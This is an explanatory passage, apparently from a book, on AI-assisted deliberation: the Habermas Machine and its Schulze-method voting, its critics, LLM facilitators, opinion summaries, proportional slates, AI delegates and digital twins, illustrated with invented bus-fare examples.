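The residents vote only on drafts that have got through a simulated election, in which the reward model predicted each resident's vote. The draft Joan would have liked best can therefore be eliminated before she sees it. In a 2026 paper about the system, Tessler and colleagues accept that such predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to put their views into words. Those people would in effect have a weaker vote. One remedy Tessler and colleagues suggest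 is to show members the predictions and let them correct any that are wrong.

The team trained the reward model on the rankings of earlier participants. Although the model was small even by the standards of the time, it predicted people's rankings better than a large general-purpose model without that training. The team also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The predicted election, which chose among the drafts, increased people's endorsement of the result more than any other part, including the one that wrote the drafts.

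### Two drafts that say the same thing

The 2024 system prevented the generative model from offering exactly the same statement twice, but nothing stopped it from offering two that differed by a few words. The voting rule has to cope with that. In this invented example, the model has written three drafts:

- **Draft A:** Children and pensioners should travel free, and everyone else should pay.
- **Draft B:** Everyone should pay except pensioners and children.
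- **Draft C:** The bus should be free for everyone.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Bill | A | B | C |
| Carol | B | A | C |
| Dee | C | A | B |
| Joan | C | B | A |

Three of the five residents want most adults to pay. If the system counted only first choices, A and C would tie with two votes each, because Carol prefers the wording of B. With one more version of the same sentence, Ann, Bill and Carol might each have a different favourite, and C would win with two of the five votes.

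Awarding points by rank has a different fault. Suppose instead that three residents rank the drafts C, A, B and the other two rank them A, B, C. A first place earns two points and a second place one. Draft A beats Draft C 7 points to 6, although three of the five residents prefer C. Without Draft B, C would have won. The spare copy helped A because A's supporters could rank it between A and C.

The Habermas Machine can use the *Schulze method*, which Markus Schulze devised in the 1990s. It compares the drafts two at a time. In the table, A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so A wins. A would still win if the model had never written B, and B would win if it had never written A, but the residents would get the same policy in every case.

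Majorities can also form a cycle, as they did over the pool, the library and the bus. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, where each chain is as strong as its narrowest victory. Suppose that in a group of nine, X beats Y by 6 to 3, Y beats Z by 7 to 2, and Z beats X by 5 to 4. The chain from X to Z through Y has a strength of 6, while Z's direct victory over X has a strength of 5. X's direct victory over Y has a strength of 6, while the chain from Y to X through Z has a strength of 5. X has the stronger chain against both Y and Z, so it wins. If all the victories are equally narrow, as they were for Ann, Bill and Carol, the result is a tie.

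The protection against copies holds only if every voter ranks the copies next to each other. People usually would, but a reward model predicts these ballots, and if it is sensitive to wording, it could rank one version first and another tenth.

An earlier version of the system combined predicted scores instead of rankings, either by averaging them or by using only the least satisfied member's score. Scores encourage exaggeration, since a resident who sounds outraged can lower the combined score of a draft she merely dislikes. Rankings limit this but don't prevent it. The system still has to treat each opening paragraph as sincere, and Tessler and colleagues expect that people who use it repeatedly may learn what to write to get their way.

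### What the 2024 experiments found

Participants chose the machine's statement over a human mediator's 56% of the time. They also rated the machine's statements as more informative, clear and unbiased. The mediators were people playing that role, and they took several minutes to write a statement, while the machine took seconds. Tessler and colleagues see the main opportunity in making deliberation quick, fair and possible on a large scale, and they put less weight on beating human mediators.

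The critiques seem to have helped. Participants approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, even after the team allowed for the extra time and effort people had put in. Human mediators had no critique round, so nobody knows how much their statements would have improved with the same feedback.

Groups were less divided on the question afterwards, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that their views converged more than in unmediated discussion. Most of the people whose answers trained the system came from an online recruitment platform, which had few users over 65. The team therefore repeated the tests in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the UK population. The main findings held, and on some topics separate groups moved in the same direction.

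That last result could mean that the same arguments persuaded people everywhere, or that one model nudged every group the same way. Tessler and colleagues found no link between bias in the statements and changes in people's beliefs. This is somewhat reassuring, provided their measure detects the kind of bias that matters.

They also checked whose opinions ended up in the statements by converting each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to the size of each group. The revised statements gave the minority more than its share, perhaps because people who dislike a draft write more useful critiques than people who are happy with it. A council might welcome this, since the people who lose a vote are the most likely to resist the result, but it doesn't count everyone equally.

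### Endorsing a statement and wanting what it says

Suppose all five residents endorse the sentence "Fares should never stop anyone who needs the bus from using it." Dee takes this to mean the bus should be free, while Ann thinks free travel for children and pensioners would be enough. The council still can't use their agreement to set a fare.

People can also endorse a statement because it describes the group accurately. Dee might approve of "Most of us think adults should pay, but some of us worry about families who can't" and still want a free bus. Others may choose a text because it is better written. The 56% figure comes from comparing two texts, so it would look the same even if both recommended something nobody much wanted.

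Tessler and colleagues define common ground as views that participants accept for the purposes of a conversation "without necessarily holding them as deep personal beliefs". By that definition, the council can use an endorsed statement as a starting point for negotiation.

The changes in people's positions are better evidence, because participants gave their views on the question itself and not only on a text about it. Still, people may have changed position because they had thought the question through, or because they were deferring to four strangers and a fluent paragraph. Asking them again some weeks later would help to distinguish the two, as it did after the poll in Dallas. The council could also ask residents who endorsed the sentence about fares whether they would accept a free bus if local tax rose by a stated amount.

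### An author who seems to have no side

Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different worry in a May 2025 letter to *Science*. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, they argue that participants may trust the system because they misunderstand it. People chose the ranking method and tuned the models, but the statement looks as if it had no author. Henrik Skaug Sætra, a technology ethics researcher, adds in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that people who believe a text is neutral may examine it less critically.

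In their 2026 paper, the developers, Tessler and colleagues, worry more about the opposite reaction, because people often distrust algorithms even when they perform better than humans. They recommend explaining how the system works and letting members inspect and revise its guesses about them. That would also answer part of Cohen and Kugelberg's objection, since a resident who has corrected a prediction knows that predictions are being made. An experiment could measure the rest of the effect by showing people the same statement under different labels, so that half believe a neighbour wrote it.

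### Five people who never meet

Sætra asks readers to imagine people in separate pods who make policy by typing to a machine. He doubts that this counts as deliberation, because much of the benefit of deliberation comes from friction between people, which helps them understand each other's values. He also notes that the 2024 experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other. In Dallas, by contrast, Democrats and Republicans warmed to each other considerably after a weekend together in person.

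Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, makes the related criticism that the design confines participation to a private space and leaves people with two tasks, producing opinions and rating them. The machine does everything in between, when members of a jury or committee would be answering each other.

Tessler and colleagues reply that people who are kept apart may be more honest, because they don't have to impress or placate anyone. Participants in the 2024 experiments mostly felt that they had influenced the outcome, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They often said they had learned about other viewpoints. Tessler and colleagues think further research is needed on whether members must trust each other to produce a good proposal or to stick to it afterwards. They add that a face-to-face meeting disadvantages everyone who isn't invited, which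 is one side of Fishkin's trilemma.

Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on what the group has to do next. Residents who only need to tell the council what fare they could accept may lose little by never meeting. The Alouette committee had to live with its agreement for years and revise it when the salmon did not respond as hoped, and its 15 meetings probably prepared it well for that.

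### Agreement as the target

The generative model writes statements that people are likely to rate highly, and the election selects the one with the best predicted rankings. Palomo Hernández argues that this overemphasises how desirable agreement is. Habermas may not have approved either. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted to organise deliberation around reaching consensus, and treated consensus as something the right kind of discussion presupposes.

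The developers answer that common ground can include a clear account of a disagreement, such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". People may also accept an outcome they dislike as legitimate because the process was fair. The developers also say that the system should produce proposals for people to criticise, amend or reject, never binding policies.

This describes a better use of the technology than the one the team tested. The 2024 system mainly produced statements of shared belief. If "Fares should be fair" gets higher predicted rankings than "We agree that children should travel free, but we are split over adults", the first will win, even though the second is far more useful to the council. An organiser who wants the second kind of statement has to ask for it explicitly and check that the voting rule doesn't discard it.

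Shared statements probably get blander as groups grow. Tessler and colleagues found that statements were informative in groups of up to five, but they warn that trying to please a very large group could produce something short and bland. For 1,000 residents, they suggest 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then merge these into one statement for every ten tables, and finally merge those ten into one. Anyone could look up what happened to their table's statement at the next stage.

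That would make the process easier to check, but it could also leave out some people's views. Suppose one resident at every table uses a wheelchair and wants ramps at the stops. If each table's statement leaves out its one unusual request, the requests of 100 people are lost at the first stage and no later stage can recover them. The extra weight that critiques give to minorities might prevent this, as might returning several statements instead of one.

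### AI facilitators in live groups

Other researchers have put language models into conversations where the members can talk to each other. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to choose between candidates, one of whom was correct. Only 32.6% of unaided groups chose correctly, compared with 56.5% of groups with an AI facilitator (26 of 46 groups in each of two versions). The odds of choosing correctly were about 2.7 times as high with a facilitator, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 6.28. This is good evidence that a facilitator can help where a right answer exists, but most public decisions also involve questions of value, which have no answer key.

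In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave groups a question of that kind. The 879 participants, in groups of three, helped divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members privately divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, and divided it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final donations.

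In the larger of two experiments, with 675 people, every group had one round without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised the discussion, and one with an AI that watched for problems such as agreeing too soon and asked questions about them. Neither AI significantly increased agreement. Agreement had little room to rise, since the median score after the first round's discussion was already 91 out of 100. Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator.

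In the transcripts, participation was about as unequal with an AI facilitator as without one, although many participants said the AI made the discussion more inclusive. Parisi and colleagues measured inequality by the variance in the number of messages each of the three members sent, which was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summariser and 2.14 with the questioner. The summariser also wrote more than the three humans together, an average of 186 words to their 128.

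Both AIs changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioner than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summariser. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, and with nine charities and two facilitators, some differences would arise by chance. But chance would produce differences this large less than one time in a thousand.

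Nobody had instructed the models to disfavour that charity. The transcripts suggest that the AI tended to repeat whatever splits people had proposed, including unusual ones. If Ann says in passing "maybe 60, 20, 20?" and the facilitator lists this as a proposal, everyone else then argues from her numbers. A human chairman could easily do the same, but the study had none for comparison. Participants also reported more trust in the process when a facilitator was present, so a council could not rely on them to notice the influence.

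Looking for common ground may itself push a group in one direction. Xia, Wang and colleagues, in *Consensus or Diversity?*, compared two AIs in discussions of Dutch climate policy. One summarised the points of agreement and suggested compromises. The other compared the conversation with a national survey of over 12,000 people, identified a type of person whose views were missing, and argued from that person's perspective. More participants moved further in the direction their group already leaned with the first AI than with the second. The experiment involved only 16 students and didn't include discussions without an AI, so it can't show that seeking agreement is worse than using no AI. But it suggests a simple precaution, which is to have the software identify whose views are missing before it drafts anything.

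### Losing practice at disagreement

Even if AI-drafted statements are accurate, people who use them may get less practice at working things out together. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a paper for the nonprofit DemocracyNext, describe seven "muscles" that citizens' assemblies exercise: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. They judge a tool by what people can do once it is gone. A tool *complements* a skill if using it strengthens the skill, as training with an abacus improves mental arithmetic, and *competes* with the skill if using it makes the skill fade.

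By this standard, they accept automatic transcription and translation, which don't replace work that people would have learned from. A first summary for the group to revise takes away a little practice but may be worth it. They put the Habermas Machine among the tools that remove what makes deliberation valuable, because members never face each other and so never feel that they depend on one another's judgement. A facilitator told them that sorting a group's ideas into themes "is the heart of the process", and that handing it to someone else would make the result feel like a lesser version.

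Their counterexample is a 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, which deliberated in seven languages. At the end of the day, software from the company Dembrane gave each member a summary in their own language, after a facilitator had checked it. The members could then revise the summary together. One of the paper's four authors runs Dembrane and so has an interest in the example, but the distinction between revising a summary and merely receiving one is reasonable.

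The evidence for lost skills is still thin. Chwalisz and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading left people doing worse once the help stopped, but negotiating a bus fare is a different sort of task. They acknowledge that many deliberation tools have not been tested this way, and that they are reasoning about the likely effects. Residents who use the machine also lose a good deal of practice only if they would otherwise have taken part in something like a citizens' assembly instead of staying at home.

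Tessler and colleagues propose that an AI could coach people before they meet by helping them test their assumptions and express their views. They also propose that a human mediator could edit the machine's drafts. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, similarly want AI to make information easier to access but leave people the slow work of understanding other views and coming to terms with them.

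A town could test this worry by randomly assigning half of its neighbourhood groups to use the machine for their first five decisions and the other half to write their own statements. Every group would then settle the sixth decision without help. If the groups that had used the machine took longer, or wrote statements that fewer of their members accepted, the difference would indicate how much using the machine had weakened their ability to settle decisions on their own.

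## Condensing thousands of opinions: summaries and proportional slates

The Habermas Machine's developers warn that a statement a thousand people can all accept will probably be bland. A council with thousands of comments to read may find a summary more useful, because it can include views that most residents reject. Language models can write such a summary in minutes. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and of people's judgements of AI-written summaries, to assess how good these summaries are.

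### Three thousand opinions

Zhu and colleagues asked Americans ten questions, with a different 300 people answering each. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and five were open-ended, such as how people would change tipping. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries from batches of these 3,000 opinions.

Each summary went to six new participants, 4,500 in all. They wrote down their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four measures:

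- **Representativeness:** how far it reflects the rater's own perspective.
- **Informativeness:** how much useful information it gives.
- **Neutrality:** whether it presents a balanced view of the issue.
- **Policy approval:** whether the rater would approve of policymakers using it to make decisions.

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models as judges instead. Zhu and colleagues gave several models the same summaries along with each rater's opinion, and compared the models' scores with the rater's. The correlation did not exceed 0.4 on any measure, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Zhu and colleagues cite biases and instability that earlier studies found in AI judges. The task is also hard because two people with the same opinion may rate a summary differently. A small model they trained on 3,600 of the human judgements did better on the remaining 900,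 with a correlation of about 0.48.

The team used this trained judge to score summaries by 18 models from 2024 and 2025, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Average scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 3.4 to 4.0 on the raters' five-point scale, though newer models may do better. The exact ranking is not very reliable because the judge and the human raters only partly agreed on how to rank the five models they both scored.

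Scores rose as a model received more opinions, then levelled off at about 100 opinions. The order of the opinions made no consistent difference in a test with two models and lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, although the paper's introduction includes sensitivity to order among its findings.

### Whose views went missing

Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two of the questions, the one about tariffs and the one about how AI had changed people's lives. They also asked participants whether their view differed from that of most Americans. The summaries were less representative of people who said yes than of everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

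The team then had software pick out opinions with unusual content, such as one person's hope that tariffs would restart conversations about race. These opinions also scored lower, by an average of 0.036 across all ten questions, compared with 0.001 for groups picked at random. The two methods mostly found different people. For example, one participant who felt in the minority had written that more data was needed on tariffs, a view many others shared.

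A gap of 0.036 is small, about 0.3 of a point on the five-point scale, but it appeared with every model. Some of it may come from the judge, which was trained on few unusual opinions and may score them less accurately. Some of it may also be appropriate, because a fair summary gives less space to a rare view than to a common one. We can't tell from the scores whether a summary gave the comment about race the half-sentence it deserved or left it out.

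Models may also neglect some kinds of comment, even common ones. *DOCKET* (2026) compared people's comments on proposed US regulations with comments that language models wrote. About 60% of the models' claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's, and only 0.8% of the models' claims drew on experience. If summaries have the same bias, the paper warns, an agency will learn "what the median lawyer would have said, which the agency already knew". The usual tests might not detect this bias. *When Models Disagree* (2026), which uses 1,260 comments on what shops must stock to accept food benefits, argues that accuracy scores can look reassuring when nobody has checked whether the result represents the public faithfully.

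### What a fair share would be

To judge whether a summary neglects a minority, we need a rule for how much space the minority should get. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes one. It replaces the summary with a *slate*, a short list of statements chosen so that together they represent the whole population. The statements can contradict each other, and a language model can write new ones if none of the participants' own statements are suitable.

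Suppose there are n people and k statements. The slate satisfies *balanced justified representation* if there is a way to assign each person to one statement, with equal numbers for each statement (give or take one), that leaves no group with the following complaint:

- The group has at least n/k members.
- Some other statement exists, written or unwritten, that every member would rate at or above a certain level.
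- Every member rates her assigned statement below that level.

Each statement in a slate needs to represent the same number of people so that readers can tell how common each view is. In a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) imagine nine people who hold one view and a tenth who holds the opposite. A slate with one statement for each view would leave nobody out, but a reader would think the group was evenly split.

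Fish and colleagues build the slate one statement at a time. With 100 people and five statements, each round has three steps:

1. A language model looks for a statement that some 20 of the remaining people would all rate as highly as possible.
2. The model predicts how each remaining person would rate it.
3. The statement joins the slate, and the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings leave with it.

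If the model does both its jobs perfectly, the finished slate always satisfies the rule. To see why, suppose 20 people had a valid complaint, meaning that all of them would rate some missing statement at least 5 but ended up with statements they rated lower. All 20 were still there at the start of the round in which the first of them left, so the missing statement was available. The model must have found one at least that good, and everyone who left in that round must have rated it at least 5. That includes the first of the 20 to leave, which contradicts the assumption that all of them ended up with less.

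### Twenty residents, then fifteen

In this invented example, 100 residents say what matters most to them about the new bus line. Low fares matter most to 45, frequent buses to 35, and step-free stops to the other 20, who use wheelchairs or push prams. Everyone gives 6 out of 6 to a statement about their own main concern. The fares and frequency groups give 4 to a statement that balances their two concerns and less to any other statement. The step-free group gives 2 to any statement that leaves out step-free stops.

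| Round | People left at the start | Statement added | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Low fares | 20 of the 45 |
| 2 | 80 | Frequent buses | 20 of the 35 |
| 3 | 60 | Low fares, in other words | 20 of the remaining 25 |
| 4 | 40 | Step-free stops | All 20 |
| 5 | 20 | A balance of fares and frequency | The last 5 and the last 15 |

Choosing the five most popular statements could have filled every place with fares and frequency, which 80 residents care about more than step-free stops. Some statements tie in the early rounds here, so the order could change depending on how the ties are broken, but step-free stops would still get a place.

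Now suppose that only 15 residents want step-free stops and 40 want frequent buses. A slate could have two statements on fares, two on frequency and one that balances them. The last statement would go to five residents who want low fares and rate it 4, and to all 15 who want step-free stops and rate it 2. The 15 have a grievance, but they need five more residents to reach the required 20. The five who want low fares could join them only if all 20 would rate some other statement above 4. If no such statement exists, the slate satisfies the rule without mentioning step-free stops.

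The process itself might do better. After four rounds on fares and frequency, the same 20 people would be left, and the model would search for something they could all accept, such as "Keep fares low and make the stops step-free". But the rule doesn't require such a statement, so the 15 would get it only by luck.

The council could instead ask for seven statements. A group would then need only 100/7 people, or about 14.3, so the 15 would qualify. Boehmer and colleagues propose a more flexible solution that limits the length of the slate and lets the number of statements vary. With a limit of 200 words, 15% of the residents are entitled to 15% of the space, or 30 words, which is enough for a sentence about step-free stops.

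Even for the full 20, the rule requires only one member to reach the level they all wanted. Suppose Dee is one of the 20 but would be just as happy with the statement on fares. If she leaves in the first round, the other 19 are one short and lose their guarantee. A stricter rule could forbid any slate where 20 people would all prefer the same missing statement to the ones they have, but Fish and colleagues show that such a rule is sometimes impossible to satisfy.

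### A slate on abortion

Fish and colleagues tried the process in August 2024. They asked 100 Americans to explain their views on abortion in their own words and to rate five sample statements. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the slate and predicted the ratings. It was poor at identifying which participants might agree with each other, so the team grouped them with separate software and had the model write a statement for each group.

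Three of the five statements on the slate were clearly in favour of abortion rights and one was clearly against. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion, but also support for legal access in cases of special hardship and an interest in making abortion less common by means other than the law.

Another 100 Americans then rated the statements, and the team assigned 20 people to each statement so as to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 felt that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two points on a seven-point scale. Only one felt less than "well" represented.

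For comparison, the team also gave GPT-4o all the original answers and asked it for five representative statements. That slate did nearly as well, with 78 people in the top two categories.

The largest group that would have preferred a statement from the simpler slate, in the sense the rule requires, had five members, and the largest that would have preferred one from the other slate had nine. Both are far below 20, so neither slate failed, although a statement on neither slate might have attracted a larger group. Abortion is also an easier test than a town's views on a bus line would be, because the main positions are well known and appear many times in a model's training data.

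### When the predictions are wrong

The proof assumes that the model always finds the best possible statement and predicts every rating correctly, but GPT-4o did neither. When Fish and colleagues compared its predictions with participants' actual ratings, the average error was 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. GPT-4o still ordered 86.7% of pairs of ratings correctly, which matters more here because the process depends on who rates a statement higher.

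Boehmer and colleagues worked out how much of the guarantee survives such errors. Let β be the largest error in any predicted rating, and let δ be how far the model's statements fall short of the best possible ones, also in rating points. A slower version of the process then guarantees only that no large enough group has members who are all more than

2β + δ

points below the level they could have shared. If β and δ are both one point, the shortfall can be three points. Twenty residents who would all rate a missing statement 6 could be sure only that at least one of them rates her own statement 3 or more.

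A model may also miss the most popular statements. If the statements it finds have only 80% of the support of the best available, a group needs 20/0.8 = 25 members before the guarantee covers it. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no other method can guarantee more on ratings when its predictions are this inaccurate. In their simulations, the slates usually did much better than this worst case.

They also built a working version and tried it on drug reviews and on comments from an earlier Polis consultation in Bowling Green. On the Bowling Green comments, its slate scored an average of 3.54 out of 6, compared with 2.54 to 3.06 for four simpler methods. But GPT-4o produced both the slate and these scores. To reduce this circularity, the team used a different procedure for scoring, but the two procedures' predictions agreed rather poorly. At least one of them must therefore predict poorly what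 the reviewers and residents thought.

Each of the five statements gets 20 people, however bad the model's predictions are. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues also suggest a check in which participants vote on the slate alongside statements written by other participants. The organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those written by participants gave a large enough group grounds for complaint. This check replaces predictions with real votes, but it covers only statements that somebody has written, and it requires a lot of reading.

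Large groups pose a separate problem because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if a model can take in only an eighth of the participants at a time, no procedure can guarantee a fair slate for every possible pattern of opinion in a reasonable time. But if opinions vary along a limited number of dimensions, as they probably do, a random sample is enough, and it doesn't have to grow with the population.

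### Similar words, opposite views

Later work applies these ideas to other choices. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) develops a guarantee for choosing a single statement. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) extends proportional representation to the views of simulated people. If simulated people leave out personal experience, as the models in *DOCKET* did, even a perfectly proportional slate of their views will omit it.

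In a deliberative poll, participants propose many more questions for the experts than there is time to answer. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for checking whether the selected questions represent all participants. The method estimates how well a question serves a participant by comparing embeddings (texts turned into lists of numbers).

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) identifies a problem with such comparisons, which is that ordinary embeddings reflect topic and wording as well as opinion. In one example, a participant wants something to be legal and religion to have no place in politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" reverses the opinion, but an ordinary embedding gave this reversed version a higher similarity to the original (0.87) than it gave a differently worded sentence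 that agreed with the original (0.82).

The team had GPT-4o write 875 sets of three like this one. A good ordinary embedding matched the original with the sentence that agreed with it only 48.3% of the time, close to chance. Three other widely used embeddings scored between 6% and 27%. The team then trained the best of these on thousands of artificial examples in which wording and opinion pointed in opposite directions, and its accuracy rose to 80.0%. GPT-4o had also written the training examples, so some of the gain may come from learning patterns in its writing.

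The results from 11 real consultations are more modest. The software had to predict from a participant's own words which of two statements she had rated higher. The training raised its accuracy from 65.2% to 68.6%. Adjusting the original embedding separately for each topic, using votes already cast, raised accuracy to 77.6%. A council that has some votes should therefore use them, though nearly a quarter of the predictions will still be wrong. Blair and colleagues say that nobody should base a binding decision on such a tool.

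Their finding also casts some doubt on earlier results, because the embeddings behind them may have partly measured wording. Zhu and colleagues used an ordinary embedding to pick out unusual opinions, and the Habermas Machine's developers used embeddings to check whose views its statements reflected.

### From a sentence back to the people behind it

If predictions and similarity scores can both mislead, people need a way to check a summary themselves. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Noveck argues that officials should be able to trace a summary back to what people said, and that the people it describes should be able to challenge it.

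*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* sets out a detailed design for tracing a draft back to the contributions that shaped it. The software splits the draft into short clauses and scores how similar each clause is to every contribution. It then removes the most likely sources and has the model rewrite the clause. If the clause changes, those contributions probably influenced it. The software also records where participants refer to each other and gives each link a confidence score. Anyone can then ask which contributions led to a clause, or what their own contribution influenced.

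The paper's example is a consultation on transport with 200 participants, 12 of whom want better access for disabled people. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but not wheelchair-accessible vehicles. One of the 12 challenges the clause and picks one of three alternatives the model offers. A slate of five statements would guarantee nothing to a group of fewer than 40, so a right to challenge the draft could matter most to these smaller groups.

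The paper proposes this but reports no tests of it. One weakness is that if 300 people ask for lower fares, removing any one of them will not change the clause on fares, so each would appear to have had no influence. The software would have to remove all 300 together to detect their influence. Tracing also reduces privacy, as the paper acknowledges. In a small town, a link from a sentence about ramps to one anonymous comment may be enough to identify its author, and people who expect that may write less frankly.

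In *Attributable by Construction*, Guan (2026) tested a simpler kind of tracing on news articles. The system breaks each article into separate claims and stores an exact quotation for each one. It groups matching claims, marks conflicting ones, and writes a summary, labeling each sentence with the claims it draws on. Readers can trace every sentence to a passage in an article, but the passage may not support the sentence, because the system can misread a quotation or group two claims that differ.

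Where several articles supported the same point, the system found 64% of the supporting sources, compared with 38% for a rival method. People checked each claim 3.4 times as fast. These useful gains may not carry over to residents' opinions, because a set of news articles mostly reports the same events, while four thousand residents may each want something slightly different.

Links from a summary to its sources also don't show which comments the summary left out. To find those, a reader has to start from a comment and look for what it influenced. A resident who finds that her comment influenced nothing has a specific omission to challenge. The council could spare her this search by publishing, next to the summary, every comment that isn't linked to any sentence in it.

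## AI delegates and predicted votes: deciding without asking everyone

A summary or a slate starts from what residents wrote about the question being decided. But a council that settles dozens of questions a year can't expect most residents to write about each one, so it might use software to estimate what they would have said. The software could predict their votes from earlier answers, or each resident could have an *AI delegate*, an AI agent that states opinions or votes on that person's behalf.

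### A delegate with a memory

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website where delegates deliberate for their users. Suppose Joan signs up:

1. An AI interviews her and records what seems worth keeping in a *memory*, a text document that she can read and edit.
2. At intervals she has chosen, her delegate looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that the memory says enough about her.
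3. It writes a short opinion in her name and ranks the statements that other delegates have proposed for the whole group. It can also propose one itself.
4. The site combines all the rankings by the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine can, and displays the winner.
5. When a delegate adds a new statement, the site puts it in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their delegates next check in, so the winner can change at any time.
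6. A weekly email shows Joan the action that a language model rates most likely to misrepresent her. She can edit it, have the delegate rewrite it, or withdraw it.

Joan can also choose a discussion herself, and the delegate then interviews her on that topic before writing an opinion. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Mean similarity was 0.745 for opinions written from memory and 0.649 for those written after a topic interview. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from delegates that users ran on their own software were just as similar (0.747), though those delegates probably used a wider range of models.

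Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who sit through one may already have more unusual views. The measure also compares embeddings, which reflect wording as well as opinion, so the delegates may be alike in style more than in what they say. But opinions from delegates with longer memories were no more distinctive and, if anything, were slightly more like the others in the same discussion (a correlation of 0.15). Low and colleagues suspect that delegates express the model's default view of a topic instead of the user's. Joan's delegate might do this on housing if her memory covers only swimming and nursing.

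The site relies on users to catch such mistakes, but only 8 of the 91 users with a delegate hosted on the site had ever revised an opinion. This is probably because few people check, though the other delegates may have got everything right. Correcting a delegate's memory also changes only what it writes from then on. If it has already misstated Joan's view in twelve discussions, she has to find and fix all twelve.

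### Predicting one person

Researchers can test whether a model can speak for someone by having it answer questions the person has also answered. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 Americans for a two-hour interview with an AI about their lives and opinions, followed by several surveys. In the current version of the paper, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later.

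| Basis for the prediction | Answers it got right |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Age, race, politics and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographic facts were barely better than guessing the most common answer. Using the interview added about ten percentage points, and most of that gain remained when the team randomly deleted 80% of the transcript (67.1%).

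Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by people's consistency with themselves, because nobody can expect a model to predict a person's answers better than that person does. For interview and survey answers together, that gives 72.8 / 79.5 ≈ 92%. Giving everybody the most common answer would score 59.3 / 79.5 ≈ 75% on the same scale, so 92% is less impressive than it sounds. The same caution applies to the often-quoted figure of 85%, which *Twin-2K-500* (2025) repeats from an early version of Park and colleagues' work.

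*Twin-2K-500* is a collection of answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions, made for building *digital twins*, models meant to answer as a particular person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) puts these twins' accuracy at about 72%, which is 88% of the rate at which people match their own earlier answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) argues that accuracy and correlation both need testing. For example, if nine in ten residents want buses on Sundays, twins that always answer yes are right 90% of the time, but the council can't use them to learn who disagrees.

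Later work suggests this is a real problem. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) cites evidence that twins correlate weakly with the people they represent, and concludes that more personal information alone is not enough. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of personality and found that many models' predictions stayed close to the population average even when their average error was low.

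Park and colleagues found more encouraging results on this point. They also had the model answer without information about any person. Simulations built from demographic facts agreed with this generic respondent 75% of the time and with the actual person only 61%. Simulations built from interviews and surveys agreed with the generic respondent 64% of the time and with the actual person 73%, so they did capture something individual. They still exaggerated how closely people's attitudes follow their ideology. The average correlation between the two was 0.38 in the simulations and 0.26 in reality, so a simulated town would look more divided between left and right than the real one. In games played for real money, no simulation predicted people's choices better than guessing that everyone would make the average choice.

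Even a perfect twin of this kind would predict only Joan's questionnaire answer, the library, and not her considered preference, the bus line.

### Right about the votes, wrong about the town

Nobody can read thousands of statements, so a consultation may need to predict the votes people don't cast. Polis, for instance, fills in missing votes with averages. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) shows that methods with similar accuracy on individual votes can give very different pictures of the group.

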